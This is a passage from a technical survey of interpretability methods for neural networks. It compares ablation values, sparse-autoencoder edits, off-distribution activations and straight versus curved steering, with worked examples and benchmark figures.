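Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) proved in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* that the number of erasure rounds can change even when the information stays the same. A simple case of their construction uses two independent random numbers, $S$ and $N$, and a classifier that predicts the sign of $S$. If the activation is $(S, N)$, the classifier uses the first coordinate. Deleting it leaves only $N$, so the procedure stops after one round.

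Now suppose the activation is $(S + N,\ N)$, which contains the same information. The classifier recovers $S$ by subtracting the second coordinate from the first. Deleting that direction leaves only the sum of the coordinates, $S + 2N$, which still depends on $S$, so the procedure needs a second round. Here too, one edit would have been enough, since subtracting $S$ from the first coordinate alone gives $(N, N)$, which contains nothing about the property.

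Ablating a single direction can fail for at least three reasons. The variable may occupy more than one dimension, the network may contain another copy of it, or the researcher may have ablated the wrong direction.

### Editing through a sparse autoencoder

Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to look for useful directions without first proposing an explanation, as DAS requires. An SAE is a separate network trained to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. Its encoder turns an activation $h$ into a list of feature strengths, $z = \mathrm{Enc}(h)$, most of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results to get $\mathrm{Dec}(z)$, an approximation of $h$.

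To edit a feature, a researcher changes its strength, which turns $z$ into $z'$, and converts the list back into an activation. Writing $\mathrm{Dec}(z')$ directly into the network has an unwanted side effect, because it also throws away everything that the SAE failed to rebuild. The remedy is to add only the change:

$$h' = h + \mathrm{Dec}(z') - \mathrm{Dec}(z).$$

Suppose one coordinate of the activation is 10, the SAE reconstructs it as 9, and the intended edit lowers the reconstructed value to 6. Direct replacement sets the coordinate to 6, which lowers it by 4, but 1 of that comes from the SAE's reconstruction error. The corrected formula sets it to 7, which lowers it by the intended 3.

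Even a small SAE reconstruction error can greatly affect a model's behavior. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. OpenVLA normally completed 68% of its tasks. They replaced its activations with the SAEs' reconstructions and made no other edit. At three of the four layers tested, success fell to between 0% and 0.2%, although the SAEs captured 91% to 99.9% of the variance in the activations. At the last layer, it fell to 34.8%.

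OpenVLA chooses each movement from a fixed set of steps, so a small error can select the wrong step, and these mistakes build up. Another robot model, π0.5, produces continuous movements and kept a success rate above 95% at every layer tested. A researcher who ablated a feature in OpenVLA by direct replacement would have seen the robot fail and might have blamed the feature.

Even with the corrected formula, the edit leaves in place any part of a variable that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Because the decoder is linear, scaling a single feature by a factor $\alpha$ adds $(\alpha - 1)z_i d_i$ to the activation, where $d_i$ is the feature's direction. This changes the activation along only one direction, so it will miss a variable that the SAE has split among several features.

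### Neurons, components, features and subspaces compared

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests which of these units works best in practice, using facts about cities and other entities. For example, with "Paris is in the continent of" as the base and a sentence about Tokyo as the source, patching the unit that supposedly holds the continent should change the answer to "Asia". The same patch on "People in Paris speak" should leave "French" unchanged. The score is the average of the two success rates, so an edit that replaces all of Paris's attributes with Tokyo's gets little credit.

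On the language model Llama 2 7B, with entities not seen in training, DAS scored 56.5%. A learned mask, which selects the set of neurons to patch, scored 52.2%. SAE features scored 48.6%, replacing the whole vector scored 40.5%, and principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, scored 39.5%. Huang and colleagues got the best result, 60.1%, from a version of DAS that they also trained to leave the other facts unchanged. No method could cleanly separate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude. Since all five supervised methods failed on these same pairs, the difficulty probably lies in the model rather than the choice of unit.

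The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs because the researchers trained DAS and the neuron masks on the outcomes of patches, but chose SAE features and principal components with an ordinary classifier. *SAEBench* (2025) instead learns a mask over SAE features for the same kind of test. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), learns such masks for neurons, principal components and SAE features. The table gives its IIA scores for Llama 3.1 8B, in per cent and averaged over layers, on three variables: a city's continent, the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question, and the carried 1 in two-digit addition.

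| Unit | Continent | Answer position | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS subspace | 75 | 77 | 54 |
| Masked neurons | 68 | 66 | 47 |
| Masked SAE features | 64 | 58 | 38 |
| Masked principal components | 62 | 53 | 37 |
| Whole vector | 53 | 46 | 35 |

DAS came first on all three. Mueller and colleagues did not find this surprising, since DAS is the only method in the table that uses the explanation to build its directions. They treat it as a ceiling for judging the others. Surprisingly, plain neurons beat the SAE features and principal components that researchers had hoped would replace them.

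Success with a mask does not show that edits to single neurons work, because the mask can choose as many neurons as it needs. A large enough set of neurons can capture most of a variable that spans them. The patch also copies whatever else those neurons hold, but this may have little effect if the other contents hardly matter to the task. In the network with two neurons, patching one neuron copies too little of the variable, and patching both copies $x_2$ as well.

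In some tests, neurons worked about as well as the alternatives. Mueller and colleagues tried to separate the position of the repeated name in the IOI task from its identity, using the four heads in GPT-2 small that steer attention away from that name. They measured the error in predicting the model's logit difference after a patch. For position, the error was 2.22 with neurons and 2.20 with DAS. The gap was wider for identity, at 2.35 with neurons and 2.08 with DAS. On school science questions, when the variable was the answer, masked neurons scored 99% at the best layer of Gemma 2 2B and DAS scored 94%. Replacing the whole vector scored 100%, which suggests that the vector at that layer contained little else that affected the output.

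*The Knowledge Microscope* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025), a study of how Gemma 2 models recall facts, found a clear advantage for SAE features. In the 2B model, ablating the selected SAE features reduced the probability of the correct answer by about 85%, compared with 45% for selected neurons. Part of the gap comes from location, because those features were in the residual stream and the neurons were in the MLP layers. Ablating SAE features from the MLP layers reduced the probability by 73%.

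Chen and colleagues also edited neurons and features differently. They set neurons directly to zero, but ablated features by writing in the SAE's reconstruction, so the reconstruction error may have added to the damage. Most importantly, an edit scores well on their measure if it destroys the answer, whether or not it leaves other facts intact. To score well on RAVEL, an edit must also leave other facts intact, which may explain why SAE features do less well there.

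A much simpler dictionary can be enough if the goal is only to control the output. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) compared several methods of making a model mention a chosen topic. The logit lens, which uses the model's output matrix as a dictionary with one entry per token, generally beat SAEs and probes on simple topics. Asking for the topic in the prompt often worked better still, because the edits tended to make the text less coherent.

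The carried 1 is the variable that none of these units has captured well. If the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, patching the carry should change the answer from 42 to 32, because the source has nothing to carry. All methods scored at chance on Gemma 2, and there were only faint signs of success on Llama 3.1. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may have no carry variable, or may encode it in a way that flat subspaces cannot capture.

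A follow-up competition provided some evidence on the second possibility. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team extended DAS with non-linear functions. On Llama 3.1, the simpler variant of this method raised the average score for a city's continent from 75% to 84%, and for its country from 58% to 70%. For the carry, it scored 53%, against 54% for ordinary DAS. Arad and colleagues warn that very flexible methods can find variables that a model does not contain, so the gains on cities need further checks. The failure on the carry makes it somewhat more likely that the model has no carry variable, but only in the places tested so far. The original benchmark tested two token positions, the end of the second number and the end of the prompt.

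## Choosing the value to write in

Suppose one component of a network always outputs a number near 10, varying between 9 and 11 for reasons unrelated to the task. A later unit passes on the answer only if this number is above 5. If a researcher ablates the component by writing in 0, the unit blocks the answer and the network fails, whereas writing in the average, 10, lets the answer through as before.

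Both results are correct. The zero edit shows that the network depends on a value above 5 there, and the average edit shows that the component carries no information about the task. A researcher who chose zero only for convenience could wrongly conclude that the component helps compute the answer.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Zero ablation tests what happens when a component contributes nothing. This suits a researcher who wants to delete the component permanently, but it can badly disrupt the rest of the model. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) cut a model down to the components that one task needs. When zeros replaced the deleted components, the model had to keep more of the others to perform well. The usual explanation is that all components write to the same residual stream, so zeroing an irrelevant one can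 disturb later components that matter.

Mean ablation keeps a component's average contribution and removes only the variation between inputs. It tests whether the task depends on that variation, assuming the average is a neutral value. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) explains when this assumption is reasonable. If the rest of the network responds linearly to the component, the mean is the constant that keeps the output closest to the original, measured by squared distance. If the response is far from linear, the mean can be an arbitrarily bad choice. Suppose a component outputs either −10 or 10, equally often, and a later unit needs an input with absolute value above 5. The mean is 0, a value the component never outputs, and substituting it breaks the task.

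An average can also reveal the input it is supposed to hide. The IOI sentences about Mary and John vary in length, so at the last position of the longest prompt, the average over all prompts is that prompt's own activation. Li and Janson avoided this by pooling the later positions into one average.

Resample ablation replaces the component's value with its value on another input, chosen at random. This tests whether the task depends on which input the component received. In the example with −10 and 10, the replacement is always a value that works, so the model can still do the task. Counterfactual ablation is a more targeted version that uses activation patching from a closely matched input, such as the same IOI sentence with other names. Researchers have to design the matching inputs, which is easy for sentences built from a template and can be impossible for ordinary text.

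### Deletion, spoofing and the optimal constant

Li and Janson distinguish two ways an ablation can harm performance. Deletion removes information the network was using. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which may make the network treat the input as a different one or may contradict what other components have computed.

A classifier with two equally common inputs shows the difference between deleting a component's information and replacing it with wrong information. The classifier normally assigns a probability of 1 to the correct label and relies entirely on one component to tell the inputs apart. If an edit only deletes that component's information, the classifier should give each label a probability of ½. The loss, which measures how far the new prediction is from the original, is then $-\ln\tfrac12 \approx 0.69$. If the edit instead replaces the component's value with its value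 from the other input, the classifier is certain of the wrong label and the loss is infinite.

To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which uses the constant that does the least damage on average:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}\big(M(x;\,a),\ M(x)\big)\big].$$

Here $M(x)$ is the network's normal output, $M(x;\,a)$ is its output when the component has the value $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. The question becomes how well the network could do the task with the best fixed value, $a^*$, in that place. There is no formula for $a^*$, so the search starts from the mean and improves it by gradient descent.

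No ablation that ignores the input can do less damage than $a^*$. Zero and mean ablation write in constants, and $a^*$ is the best constant by definition. Resample ablation writes in random values, so its loss is an average of the losses from different constants, which can't be lower than the smallest of them. These methods all delete the information the component carried about the input, so any damage beyond that done by $a^*$ must come from spoofing.

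Spoofing accounts for most of the damage in practice. Li and Janson ablated each of the 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. For the median component, substituting the optimal constant did 33.0% as much damage as substituting the mean, 17.7% as much as resampling and 11.1% as much as zeroing. The component ranking from optimal ablation was also the closest to that from counterfactual ablation, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.590 for zero ablation.

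Optimal ablation cannot find a neutral constant if every possible value of the component conveys something specific about the input. It may also find a value that makes the network use a mechanism it does not normally use for the task. Li and Janson think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because spare mechanisms would waste the network's capacity.

Another approach is to train the network with random components switched off, so that it learns to treat zero as "no information". But this produces a different network, which is probably harder to interpret because training rewards it for spreading the same computation over many components.

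### Leaving the natural distribution

The natural distribution consists of the activations that a network produces on ordinary inputs without intervention. An edited activation diverges from this distribution if ordinary inputs almost never produce it. The 0 in the opening example diverges because the component's output is always near 10. An activation can also diverge when each coordinate has an ordinary value but the combination never occurs.

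Grant and colleagues prove this for a simple shape. Suppose the natural activations for one class of inputs fill a disc with centre $c$ and radius $r$, in the plane of two neurons. Take two points on the edge and copy the first coordinate from the source into the base:

$$\text{source} = c + (r,\,0), \qquad \text{base} = c + (0,\,r), \qquad \text{patched} = c + (r,\,r).$$

The patched point is $\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt2$ from the centre, about 41% farther out than the edge. This is the worst case, since neither coordinate can differ from the centre by more than $r$. In general, the patched point is outside the disc when $u_1^2 + v_2^2 > r^2$, where $u_1$ is the source's difference from the centre in the first coordinate and $v_2$ is the base's difference in the second.

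Most other shapes have the same problem. If patching any coordinates from one point of a shape into another always gives a point in the shape, then the shape must contain every combination of the values its coordinates take. We can build any such combination by starting with a point that has the right first coordinate and patching in the other coordinates one at a time from points that have the right values. Each patch gives another point in the shape, so the final combination is in the shape too. Among convex shapes, which have no dents or holes, only boxes aligned with the neuron axes meet this condition.

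The same argument applies to the rotated coordinates that DAS learns. Its patches are guaranteed to stay natural only if every value of the patched variable occurs with every value of the rest of the activation. Variables that are correlated in ordinary text fail this condition even if DAS finds exactly the right subspace.

### How far common methods diverge

Grant and colleagues also measured divergence for three common methods. They measured the straight-line distance between each edited activation and a natural activation that the edit was meant to imitate. They also compared whole sets of activations using the earth mover's distance (EMD), which is roughly the smallest average distance that the points in one set would have to move to match the other set.

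The first method was mean-difference patching, which steers with a difference of averages. It was tested by repeating an earlier experiment on how a language model tracks which attribute belongs to which entity, using 100 contexts and every layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The second was SAE reconstruction, tested on 2,000 activations from layer 25 of the same model. The third was Boundless DAS, tested on Alpaca's price-bracket task with 1,000 patched activations.

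For all three methods, the EMD between edited and natural activations was larger than the EMD among natural activations. This was true even of mean-difference patching and DAS, which are known to change the output accurately. The SAE result applies to replacing activations directly with their reconstructions, so edits that add only the change may diverge less.

EMD can be misleading when natural activations lie near a manifold, a surface that may be curved. For example, the centre of a small ring is close to every point on the ring but isn't on it. Grant and colleagues supplement EMD with more local measures. One fits a flat surface to the nearest natural activations and measures the edited activation's distance from it. Another tests how well a weighted average of natural neighbours can reproduce the edited activation. A third estimates the density of natural activations at that point.

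### Harmless divergence

A large divergence may have no effect on the network. The next layer multiplies the activation by a weight matrix $W$, and some changes disappear in that multiplication. A slide from Grant and colleagues gives this example:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 2 & -2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad v = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Wv = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

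The null space of $W$ is the set of vectors $v$ for which $Wv = 0$. Adding one of these vectors to an activation $h$ does not affect a claim about what the layer computes, because $W(h + v) = Wh$.

Grant and colleagues extend the idea to the rest of the network. If $\psi$ is the function from an activation to the output, and $X$ is a set of activations, the behavioural null space contains every $v$ for which $\psi(x + v) = \psi(x)$ for all $x$ in $X$. Adding such a $v$ does not affect the output, but it may still alter a layer in between, which can mislead a researcher studying that layer.

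Divergence can also be harmless if it does not cross a decision boundary. Suppose the network uses only the sign of a variable $b$, but $b$ tends to be 1 when another variable $a$ is low and 3 when $a$ is high. Patching $b$ from an input with low $a$ into one with high $a$ produces a high $a$ with $b = 1$, a combination that never occurs naturally. The output stays the same because $b$ is still positive, so the divergence does not undermine the claim that the network reads $b$ along that direction.

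### Hidden pathways

Divergence is pernicious, in the terms of Grant and colleagues, when it produces an effect through a part of the network that natural inputs leave inactive. They demonstrate this with a network that takes an activation of four numbers and passes it through three units:

$$\begin{aligned}
u_1 &= \max(0,\ 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5),\\
u_2 &= \max(0,\ h_2 - 0.5),\\
u_3 &= \max(0,\ h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4).
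\end{aligned}$$

The network assigns the input to class A if $u_1 + u_2 + u_3$ is above 0, and to class B otherwise. Each class has two natural activations. The average for class A minus the average for class B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding this vector to a class B activation should change the network's output to A.

| Activation | $h$ | $u_1,\ u_2,\ u_3$ | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first case | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25, 0, 0 | A |
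| A, second case | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0 | A |
| B, first case | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | B |
| B, second case | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | B |
| B, first case, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0, 0, 0.5 | A |
| B, second case, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25, 0, 0 | A |

The edit succeeds in both cases, but in the first it works only because it activates $u_3$, which is zero for every natural activation. A researcher who looked only at the output would mistake this for evidence about how the network normally recognises class A.

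Grant and colleagues suggest moving an edited activation to the nearest point between the natural class-A activations and checking whether the effect survives. Here that point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which activates no unit, so the edited input returns to class B. They take this as confirmation that the divergence caused the effect. But the same check cancels the edit's effect in the second case, which used no hidden unit, because the point is the average of the two class-A activations and the network does not classify that average as A. The check can therefore reject an edit that used an ordinary pathway.

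Patching in a natural value can also activate hidden pathways. In another example from Grant and colleagues, the output is the sign of $h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac12 h_3 + \tfrac12 h_4$, and $h_1$ always equals $h_2$, so they cancel and only $h_3$ and $h_4$ affect the output. The base is (1, 1, 1, 1), with a total of 1, and the source is (3, 3, −1, −1), with a total of −1. Patching only $h_2$ gives (1, 3, 1, 1), with a total of −1. This reproduces the source's output exactly, although $h_2$ normally has no net influence. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that such exact cancellation is unlikely in real networks, but there is a separate dispute about real cases of edits that work through unused pathways.

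### Dormant behavioural changes

An edit may seem to work and still leave behind a change that appears only in another context. To show this, Grant and colleagues add a third class and a context value $k$ to their network. It now chooses the class with the highest score, and a tie between A and B goes to A:

$$A = u_1 + u_2 + 0.5u_3, \qquad B = 0.25, \qquad C = u_3 + k - 1.$$

After the edit to the first class-B case, $u_3$ is 0.5. The scores for A and B are both 0.25, and the score for C is $k - 0.5$. With $k = 0$, the network chooses A, as intended. With $k = 1$, the score for C is 0.5, so the network chooses C. Without the edit, $u_3$ would be zero and the network could choose C only if $k$ were above 1.25. The edit makes the network more sensitive to its context, and a researcher who tested only small values of $k$ would not notice.

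Researchers can't test every context, so Grant and colleagues recommend reporting any divergence outside the null space and repeating edits in varied contexts. They also suggest checking whether an edit activates units that are silent on natural inputs.

### The counterfactual latent loss

DAS normally rewards a patch only for producing the right output, so it has no reason to avoid unnatural activations. The counterfactual latent (CL) loss gives it one. Suppose a patch should produce an activation in which one variable has the value $u$ and another has the value $w$. The researcher finds natural inputs with exactly those values and averages their activations to get a target, $h_{\text{CL}}$. The loss is smaller the closer the patched activation $\hat h$ is to this target and the more nearly it points in the same direction:

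$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}} = \tfrac12\,\lVert \hat h - h_{\text{CL}} \rVert^2 - \tfrac12\cos(\hat h,\ h_{\text{CL}}).$$

Grant and colleagues added a multiple of this loss to the ordinary Boundless DAS loss on the price-bracket task. With a small multiple, the EMD fell and interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) stayed as high as before. Because prices vary continuously, few prompts in the dataset had exactly the right combination of values, so the team had to generate a matching prompt for each patch.

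They then tested a modified CL loss on simulated activations. This version applied only within the subspaces that DAS had learned and no longer rewarded the right output. Two dimensions determined which of ten classes an activation belonged to, and sixteen more contained noise. The EMD along the two meaningful dimensions fell from 0.032 with ordinary DAS to 0.007 with the CL loss, while IIA rose from 99.7% to 99.9%.

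Alignments with lower divergence also transferred better to new classes. Grant and colleagues trained alignments on a tightly spaced group of classes and tested them on a widely spaced group, and vice versa. The CL loss gave higher accuracy than ordinary DAS. Across 30 alignments, divergence during training accounted for 73% of the variance in accuracy on the other group. An increase of 0.1 in EMD was associated with a drop of about 3.4 percentage points in IIA. The alignments came from three training objectives, so other differences between the objectives may explain part of the correlation.

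The CL loss reduces the risk of hidden pathways but does not rule them out, since even a small divergence can activate one. Its target is an average, so it can also be unnatural. In the four-number network, averaging the two class-A activations gives a point that the network assigns to class B. The same could happen whenever the natural activations for one value form separate clusters or lie along a curve.

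### Steering too far

Steering is especially likely to push activations outside their natural distribution, because the researcher can make the edit as strong as they like. Grant and colleagues mention experiments that multiplied feature values by up to 15. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of what happens as the strength increases.

An intervention's effects on preference and utility are measured separately. For the prompt "Write a short review for this restaurant", preference is the log-odds of a positive review against a negative one. Utility is the log-odds that the model produces either review rather than something else, such as gibberish or an irrelevant answer.

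The model assumes that an activation becomes less usable as steering moves it away from the activation manifold. If $m$ is the steering strength, a validity function describes this decay:

$$D(m) = \left(1 + \frac{(m - m_0)^2}{L}\right)^{-p}.$$

The constant $m_0$ is the strength at which the steered activation meets the manifold, while $L$ and $p$ control how quickly validity falls on either side. Xu and colleagues use separate constants for positive and negative steering. Preference and utility then follow

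$$\text{preference} = (\alpha m + \beta)\,D(m) + b, \qquad \text{utility} = \beta' D(m) + b'.$$

Stronger steering raises preference through $\alpha m$ but lowers it through $D(m)$. Utility has no term that increases with $m$, on the assumption that the steering direction has little to do with whether an answer is coherent.

For example, with $m_0 = 0$, $L = 4$, $p = 1$, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = b = 0$, validity is 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 at strengths of 1, 2 and 4, so preference is 0.8, 1.0 and 0.8. Doubling the strength from 2 to 4 weakens the intended effect and makes the output much less coherent.

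Xu and colleagues fitted these curves to Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. Preference rose almost linearly at first and then levelled off, while utility was highest near zero strength and fell on both sides. For steering vectors, the curves explained 93% to 99% of the variance. However, $D(m)$ has six adjustable constants, counting both sides, and the fits use steering strength and outputs rather than measured distances from the manifold. The close fit therefore shows that the formula describes the decline well, but it is only indirect evidence that leaving the manifold causes the decline.

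### When leaving the distribution is the point

One objection to this concern is that experiments are supposed to create conditions that do not arise naturally. If two variables always change together on ordinary inputs, a researcher has to separate them to find out which one affects the output. Similarly, testing whether a direction lies in the null space requires moving the activation along it.

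Avoiding divergence completely would also rule out most interventions. Li and Janson point out that a neuron's value can usually be predicted almost exactly from the other neurons in its layer, so nearly any new value is inconsistent with theirs. They argue that spoofing, which gives later layers wrong information about the input, is the more precise concern. An unnatural value does no harm if later layers process it just like the original. Spoofing can happen even with a natural value, as when a resampled activation makes the network confident of another input's answer.

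Because the harm from a divergence depends on the claim being made, Grant and colleagues distinguish finding *a* pathway that does something from finding *the* pathway that does it. In the four-number network, the edit that activates $u_3$ is good evidence that the network has a route to class A through that unit, but poor evidence about which route it takes on natural inputs. The dependence on the claim also rules out a complete list of harmless divergences.

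Grant and colleagues propose a practical test for claims that are only about the output. The researcher fits a flat surface to the nearest natural activations of the intended class and isolates the part of the edited activation that lies off that surface. The researcher then adds only this part to many natural activations. If the output barely changes in every case, the divergence is probably harmless, although it could still affect the output in a context outside the test set.

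## Straight-line edits to variables that lie on a curve

Steering can push an activation out of its natural distribution if the added vector is too large. A moderate edit can do the same when a variable's natural activations lie along a curve, because a straight line between two points on the curve does not follow it. Days of the week are the standard example, though researchers disagree about how much the curve matters even there.

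### The linear representation hypothesis

Steering with a fixed vector relies on the linear representation hypothesis. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, divide it into two claims: that a language model represents every feature along a one-dimensional line, and that each activation is a sum of a few such features. In symbols,

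$$h = \sum_i f_i v_i,$$

where $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i$ is its strength, which is zero for most features on any one input. Adding $\alpha v_i$ then raises the strength of feature $i$ by $\alpha$ and leaves the others unchanged. The same vector works for every input, and half the vector produces half the change.

Engels and colleagues questioned the first claim. They looked for multidimensional features that no rotation could split into independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. A place's location can be split into latitude and longitude, but a position on a circle can't be split into independent parts because its horizontal coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the vertical one.

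To find such features, they grouped sparse autoencoder (SAE) features with similar directions and plotted the activations that each group reconstructed. In GPT-2 small, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. Mistral 7B, a larger model, had circles for days and months. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B suggested that the models used these circles for arithmetic with days and months. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) lists other shapes reported since, including a helix for numbers.

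A circle lies in a plane, so patching both coordinates of that plane from another input produces a natural value. Problems arise when an edit goes only part of the way from one value to another.

### Halfway from Monday to Thursday

Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. Monday and Thursday are three steps apart, or about 154 degrees. The midpoint of the straight line between them is only $\cos 77^\circ \approx 0.22$ from the centre. The midpoint of the shorter arc between them is 1 from the centre, like the days themselves, and lies halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday.

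| Day | Distance from the line's midpoint | Distance from the arc's midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.97 | 1.25 |
| Tuesday | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Wednesday | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Thursday | 0.97 | 1.25 |
| Friday | 1.15 | 1.80 |
| Saturday | 1.22 | 2.00 |
| Sunday | 1.15 | 1.80 |

The line's midpoint does not clearly represent any day. It is only slightly closer to Tuesday and Wednesday than to Monday and Thursday, and Saturday, the furthest day, is only about 50% further away than Tuesday. Tuesday or Wednesday is the nearest day for only 29% of the line's length, compared with 67% of the arc's.

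### Steering along a fitted curve

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested whether edits that follow the curve give better results than straight-line edits. They gave Llama 3.1 8B addition questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as "What day is two days after Monday?" They edited the residual stream at the last token after layer 28 of 32, where the model's answer is largely determined.

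They fitted the activation manifold in three steps:

1. Reduce the activations to the 64 dimensions along which they vary most.
2. Average the activations of all questions with the same answer. This gives one point, or centroid, for each day.
3. Draw a smooth curve, a cubic spline, through the centroids in order. For days and months the curve closes into a loop.

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve, the behaviour manifold, to the model's outputs. Each output is a list of probabilities, one for each possible answer and one for all other tokens combined. They averaged the lists for each correct answer, took square roots so that ordinary distance became a standard measure of difference between distributions, and again drew a spline through the resulting points. For weekdays this curve is also a loop, because the model gives most of its remaining probability to the days next to its answer.

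Both kinds of steering replace the activation with a point on a path from a start centroid $h_0$ to an end centroid $h_1$. As $t$ goes from 0 to 1, the paths are

$$\pi_{\text{lin}}(t) = (1-t)\,h_0 + t\,h_1, \qquad \pi_{\text{m}}(t) = s\big((1-t)\,u_0 + t\,u_1\big).$$

Here $u$ is a position along the fitted curve, such as 0 for Monday and 3 for Thursday, and $s$ converts this position into an activation. Linear steering averages the two activations, while manifold steering averages the two positions and converts the result into an activation with $s$.

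Wurgaft and colleagues tried 50 points on each path and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts. With manifold steering, the probability moved steadily from each day to the next. With linear steering, it jumped between days that are not neighbours, an effect they call "teleportation". Near the middle of some straight paths, unrelated tokens together had more probability than any single answer.

To measure how natural the outputs were, they calculated each output's distance from the nearest point on the behaviour manifold. The distance between two distributions $p$ and $q$ is

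$$d(p, q) = -\log \sum_i \sqrt{p_i q_i}.$$

The sum inside the logarithm measures overlap and equals 1 when the distributions are identical. The path's output energy is the sum of the distances over all 50 points, and lower energy means more natural outputs. On weekdays, the energy was 0.34 for manifold steering and 0.93 for linear steering. On ages, it was 5.21 for manifold steering and 13.49 for linear steering. Across the four tasks, manifold steering's energy was lower by a factor of 2.8 on average.

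The weekday figures are small in absolute terms. An energy of 0.93 spread over 50 points corresponds to a typical overlap of about 98% with a natural output. For age, the typical overlap was about 76% with linear steering and 90% with manifold steering, so the choice of path mattered much more.

### From outputs back to activations

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, choosing a path along the behaviour manifold and searching for activations that would make the model produce the outputs along it. The search started from a straight line and had no access to the activation manifold. If that manifold reflects how the model produces its answers, the search should bend the line towards it.

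They scored each path with an $R^2$ that equals 1 if it lies exactly on the manifold-steering path.

| Task | Energy, linear | Energy, manifold | $R^2$, straight line | $R^2$, path found from outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.24 | 0.47 |

The search moved towards the curve in every task, which is good evidence that the curve is more than a convenient way to join the centroids. However, the match for ages is weak. The search could change only 32 of the 64 dimensions, which may have limited the match, but the same restriction applied to the other tasks.

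### A grid and a car on a hill

A variable may need more than one coordinate. In another test, Wurgaft and colleagues assigned unrelated words to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model a sequence of 2,048 words from a random walk between neighbouring squares. The model learned from the sequence alone which words were neighbours, and its activations formed a curved sheet. Steering along one coordinate of the sheet moved the prediction only up or down the grid, and steering along the other moved it only sideways. Linear steering again made the prediction jump between distant squares.

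Wurgaft and colleagues also trained a small network to predict the next video frame of a car rocking up and down a valley. The activations for the car's position lie on a curve that folds back on itself, so two distant positions can have similar activations. Straight-line distances between activations had almost no correlation (0.06) with distances along the behaviour manifold. When they steered the car from one position to another along the straight path, the car in the frames was blurred or its position was ambiguous, while steering along the curved path produced a car that moved smoothly uphill.

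The frames are better evidence than the correlations in this case. The network does not output probabilities for the car's position, so Wurgaft and colleagues calculated them from the distances between an activation and the average activation for each position. Because this "behaviour" is calculated from the activations themselves, the method itself produces some of the agreement between the two manifolds.

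### Where the two paths agree

The two paths start and end at the same centroids, so a full-strength linear edit can change Monday to Thursday without visiting the points in between. The shape of the path matters for edits that stop partway or overshoot. In the idealised circle, moving 1.5 times the distance from Monday to Thursday along the straight line gives a point well outside the circle that is still nearest to Thursday, whereas moving 1.5 times the distance along the arc gives a point between Friday and Saturday.

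A straight edit can still fail if it reuses a vector from elsewhere on the curve. The vector that turns Monday into Tuesday does not turn Thursday into Friday. Added to Thursday, it gives a point at 1.76 times the normal radius, and the nearest day is still Thursday. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which steers image generators, avoids this by computing a new vector for each activation:

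$$h' = h + \gamma\big(e(h) + \alpha\big) - \gamma\big(e(h)\big).$$

The function $e$ estimates the activation's current position on a learned curve, and $\gamma$ converts a position into an activation. If the curve is a straight line, the difference between the last two terms is the same for every $h$, and the formula reduces to ordinary steering. *PersonaManifold* (2026), a study of how language models represent personas, found that straight and curved paths nearly coincide where the manifold is almost flat. Goodfire, an interpretability company, argues for following curves in *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, but accepts that linear steering works for a concept that lies on a straight line.

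### How fair was the comparison?

Wurgaft and colleagues' two methods differed in how much of the activation they replaced, as well as in the shape of the path. Linear steering overwrote the entire activation with a point between two averages, while manifold steering overwrote only the 64 fitted dimensions and kept the rest of the prompt's own activation. Some of the difference in energy could therefore come from linear steering erasing information about the prompt. Testing a straight path within the same 64 dimensions would separate the two effects.

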